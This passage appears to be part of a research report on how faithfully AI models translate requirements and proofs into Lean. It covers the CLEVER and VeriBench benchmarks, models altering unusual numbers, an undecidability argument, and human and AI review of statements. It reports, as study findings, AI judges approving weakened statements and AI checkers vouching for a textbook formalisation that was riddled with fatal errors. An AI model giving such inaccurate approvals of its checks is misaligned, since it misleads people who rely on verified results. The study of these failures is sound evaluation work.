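CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems. For each one, a model reads an English description, writes a formal specification in Lean, and has to prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three AI agents on CLEVER. Over several runs, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems, but proved only 41.6 per cent equivalent to the reference.

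Most of the difference came from mistakes in the references. The audit found flaws in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 15 of the flawed references, the writer put "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. The faulty version requires that the list isn't empty and that the program returns its largest number. No program can satisfy this, because it is false for the empty list.

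Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the others, so even a complete proof often didn't reveal that the reference was flawed.

The 98.8 per cent figure is partly a self-assessment, because Claude judged whether each specification was a reasonable reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected its judgements and found them reliable.

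Results were much worse on a second benchmark. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to translate Python programs into Lean, state theorems about the programs' behaviour, and prove them. A language model then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the theorems matched those in a reference file. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both averaged about 0.10, although every file they wrote was valid Lean. The best of the five systems reached 0.156.

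Differences between models don't explain this contrast. GPT-5.4 took both tests, and it wrote valid specifications for 93 per cent of the CLEVER problems.

A better explanation is that the tasks differ. A CLEVER description states what the function should do, whereas in VeriBench the agent must decide which properties of a program are worth proving. For a sorting program, the agent might prove that the output is as long as the input and that sorting it again changes nothing. Both properties are true, but they don't match a reference that requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input.

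The scores also measure different things. The 98.8 per cent figure counts every defensible reading of the description as correct, while VeriBench scores measure similarity to one reference. Those references may have problems, since only 57 per cent of their theorems had complete proofs. The judge's reliability is also uncertain, because Miranda and colleagues didn't calibrate the one that produced the scores. They compared a different AI judge with human ratings and found a moderate correlation of 0.61.

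So neither result gives an error rate for specifications. CLEVER suggests that good models can formalise a short, clear requirement. VeriBench suggests that they often choose different properties from an expert when nobody has told them what to prove. A team verifying an existing AI system would have to choose the properties as well as formalise them, and the choice is harder to check because a reviewer has to notice that a theorem is missing.

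### Models that correct what they should translate

A translator should keep unusual details, even if they look like mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this on seven models. They took mathematics problems with written proofs and made 2,637 small edits, such as changing one number or reversing one sign. They then checked whether each Lean translation contained the edit or the original.

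When the changed number or symbol was in the proof, five of the models kept it in only about 6 per cent of clear cases. The two models built for translating proofs kept it in 42 and 26 per cent. In one example, the edited proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², and the model wrote 4 = 2² in Lean.

Edits to the theorem matter more for verification, because they change what is being proved. All seven models kept these edits more often. ProofBridge, one of the two specialised models, kept about 80 per cent of them on miniF2F, while the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 23 per cent.

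Suppose a company requires a heater to switch off at 38 degrees, although most heaters of its kind switch off at 40. A model that tends to replace unusual values with familiar ones might write 40 in the formal statement, and the resulting proof would be valid for the wrong limit.

The experiment probably overstates this danger. Many of the edits made the mathematics wrong, and the prompts called for Lean code that compiles, so there was a reason for the models to correct the mathematics. A requirement of 38 degrees isn't an error, and a prompt can include an instruction to preserve every number.

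Wording also affects translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 17 to 23 per cent of the miniF2F problems and proofs without error, depending on how Gui and colleagues had paraphrased them.

### Is perfect translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful translation is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, pₑ, and defines m as the smallest natural number n for which

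```
pₑ(n, x₁, ..., x₉) = 0
```

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is simple algebra, provided that m exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no m, the text refers to nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. The translator therefore has to know whether m exists, and no algorithm can always determine that:

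1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, ..., x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem.
2. For that polynomial, m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. So a translator that always knew whether m exists could determine, for any program, whether it halts on every input.
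4. No algorithm can do this. It would remain impossible even with a device that could tell whether a given program halts on a given input, which is already beyond any computer.

More complicated definitions of m lead to problems that are harder still, without limit.

Lean doesn't prevent a bad translation here. A model can define m with a library function that returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty. For example, the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the set is empty and m doesn't exist. The Lean version still sets m = 0 and r = 1, and the proof passes Lean's check.

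The argument rules out a translator that handles every possible text and is never wrong. It doesn't show that mistakes are common in ordinary requirements, or that nobody can find them. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, yet Claude proved that 239 particular programs exit normally. A translator can also return "unknown" or request a proof from the author that m exists. Bastounis and colleagues stress that a trustworthy translator must sometimes refrain from translating, and they regard building one as a major open problem.

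### When the proof differs from the paper

An unfaithful translation of a proof can still prove the same theorem. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof they supplied wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check confirms that the theorem is true, but the original proof is still wrong.

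They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem uses five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. If the final statement and its definitions are right, a valid proof establishes the theorem, whether or not the proof follows the paper. The mismatches matter to people who want to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its intermediate results. A team that needs to know whether a system meets its specification can ignore them and concentrate on the specification.

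### Having people read the statements

Human review is necessary but not enough. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 statements in Lean, each the main result of a paper in a leading journal. After experts had reviewed the statements, the team audited them with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found mistakes in 11. The audits also revealed that seven of the papers omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the published theorem was false.

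In one of the seven, the theorem bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ. This fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then 0. Specialists would assume that ℓ is at least 2, but a formal statement has to include this assumption.

Errors are also common in larger collections. Browning and colleagues note that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 Lean statements, had received 511 corrections by October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

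Software can make the reading easier. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalises economics research, shows reviewers the paper's statement next to the Lean statement and a translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The model that writes this translation doesn't see the paper, so it can't copy its statement. *EconCSLib* still describes checking statements as its main bottleneck. One recurring error is a statement that assumes something it should prove.

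Relying on AI judges alone to check statements is risky. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9 per cent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements, but it recognised only 52.4 per cent of the correct ones. Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, but other AI models had done most of the checking for accuracy. Meta had counted more than half of one book as formalised, but a member of the Lean community who then examined it could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

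### Testing a specification

A team can test a specification much as it would test a program, most simply by trying cases with known answers. Setting every number to 0 exposes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A specification of sorting should accept [1, 2, 3] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2] and reject [1, 1, 1]. A specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts both.

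Such tests miss many errors if a program chooses the cases. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier automated test flagged 18 of CLEVER's references, while their own audit flagged 80. Browning and colleagues instead had their AI auditors choose special cases to prove or disprove. They also encouraged the auditors to look for an easy proof of the whole theorem, since an easy proof could mean the statement was wrong.

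Another method is to try to prove consequences that ought to follow from the specification. For `combine`, one could have tried to prove from the theorem about denies that a single allow gives the answer allow. The attempt would have failed, revealing that the specification was incomplete. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) mentions a measure called BPF that scores translations in a similar way, by testing what follows from them.

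### Comparing independent versions

Two people or models can also formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. CLEVER's results suggest that this catches many errors. Claude proved its own specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of the 80 problems where the audit found no flaw in the reference or its supporting definitions, but for only 2 of the 81 where it found one. The true detection rate may be lower, because the audit partly used these same proof attempts to decide which references were flawed.

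In the two exceptions, no program could satisfy either specification. The theorem to prove was that a program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other, which is trivially true if no program meets either. Sosso and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by requiring an example program that provably meets each specification.

Agreement is weaker evidence if both versions come from the same model, since the model may misread the requirement the same way twice. Two versions can also disagree without either being wrong. For 13 of the CLEVER problems, Claude's specification and the reference were both reasonable but never equivalent. They differed most often on which inputs the requirement covers, for example whether it covers an empty list, and only the person who wrote the requirement can settle that.
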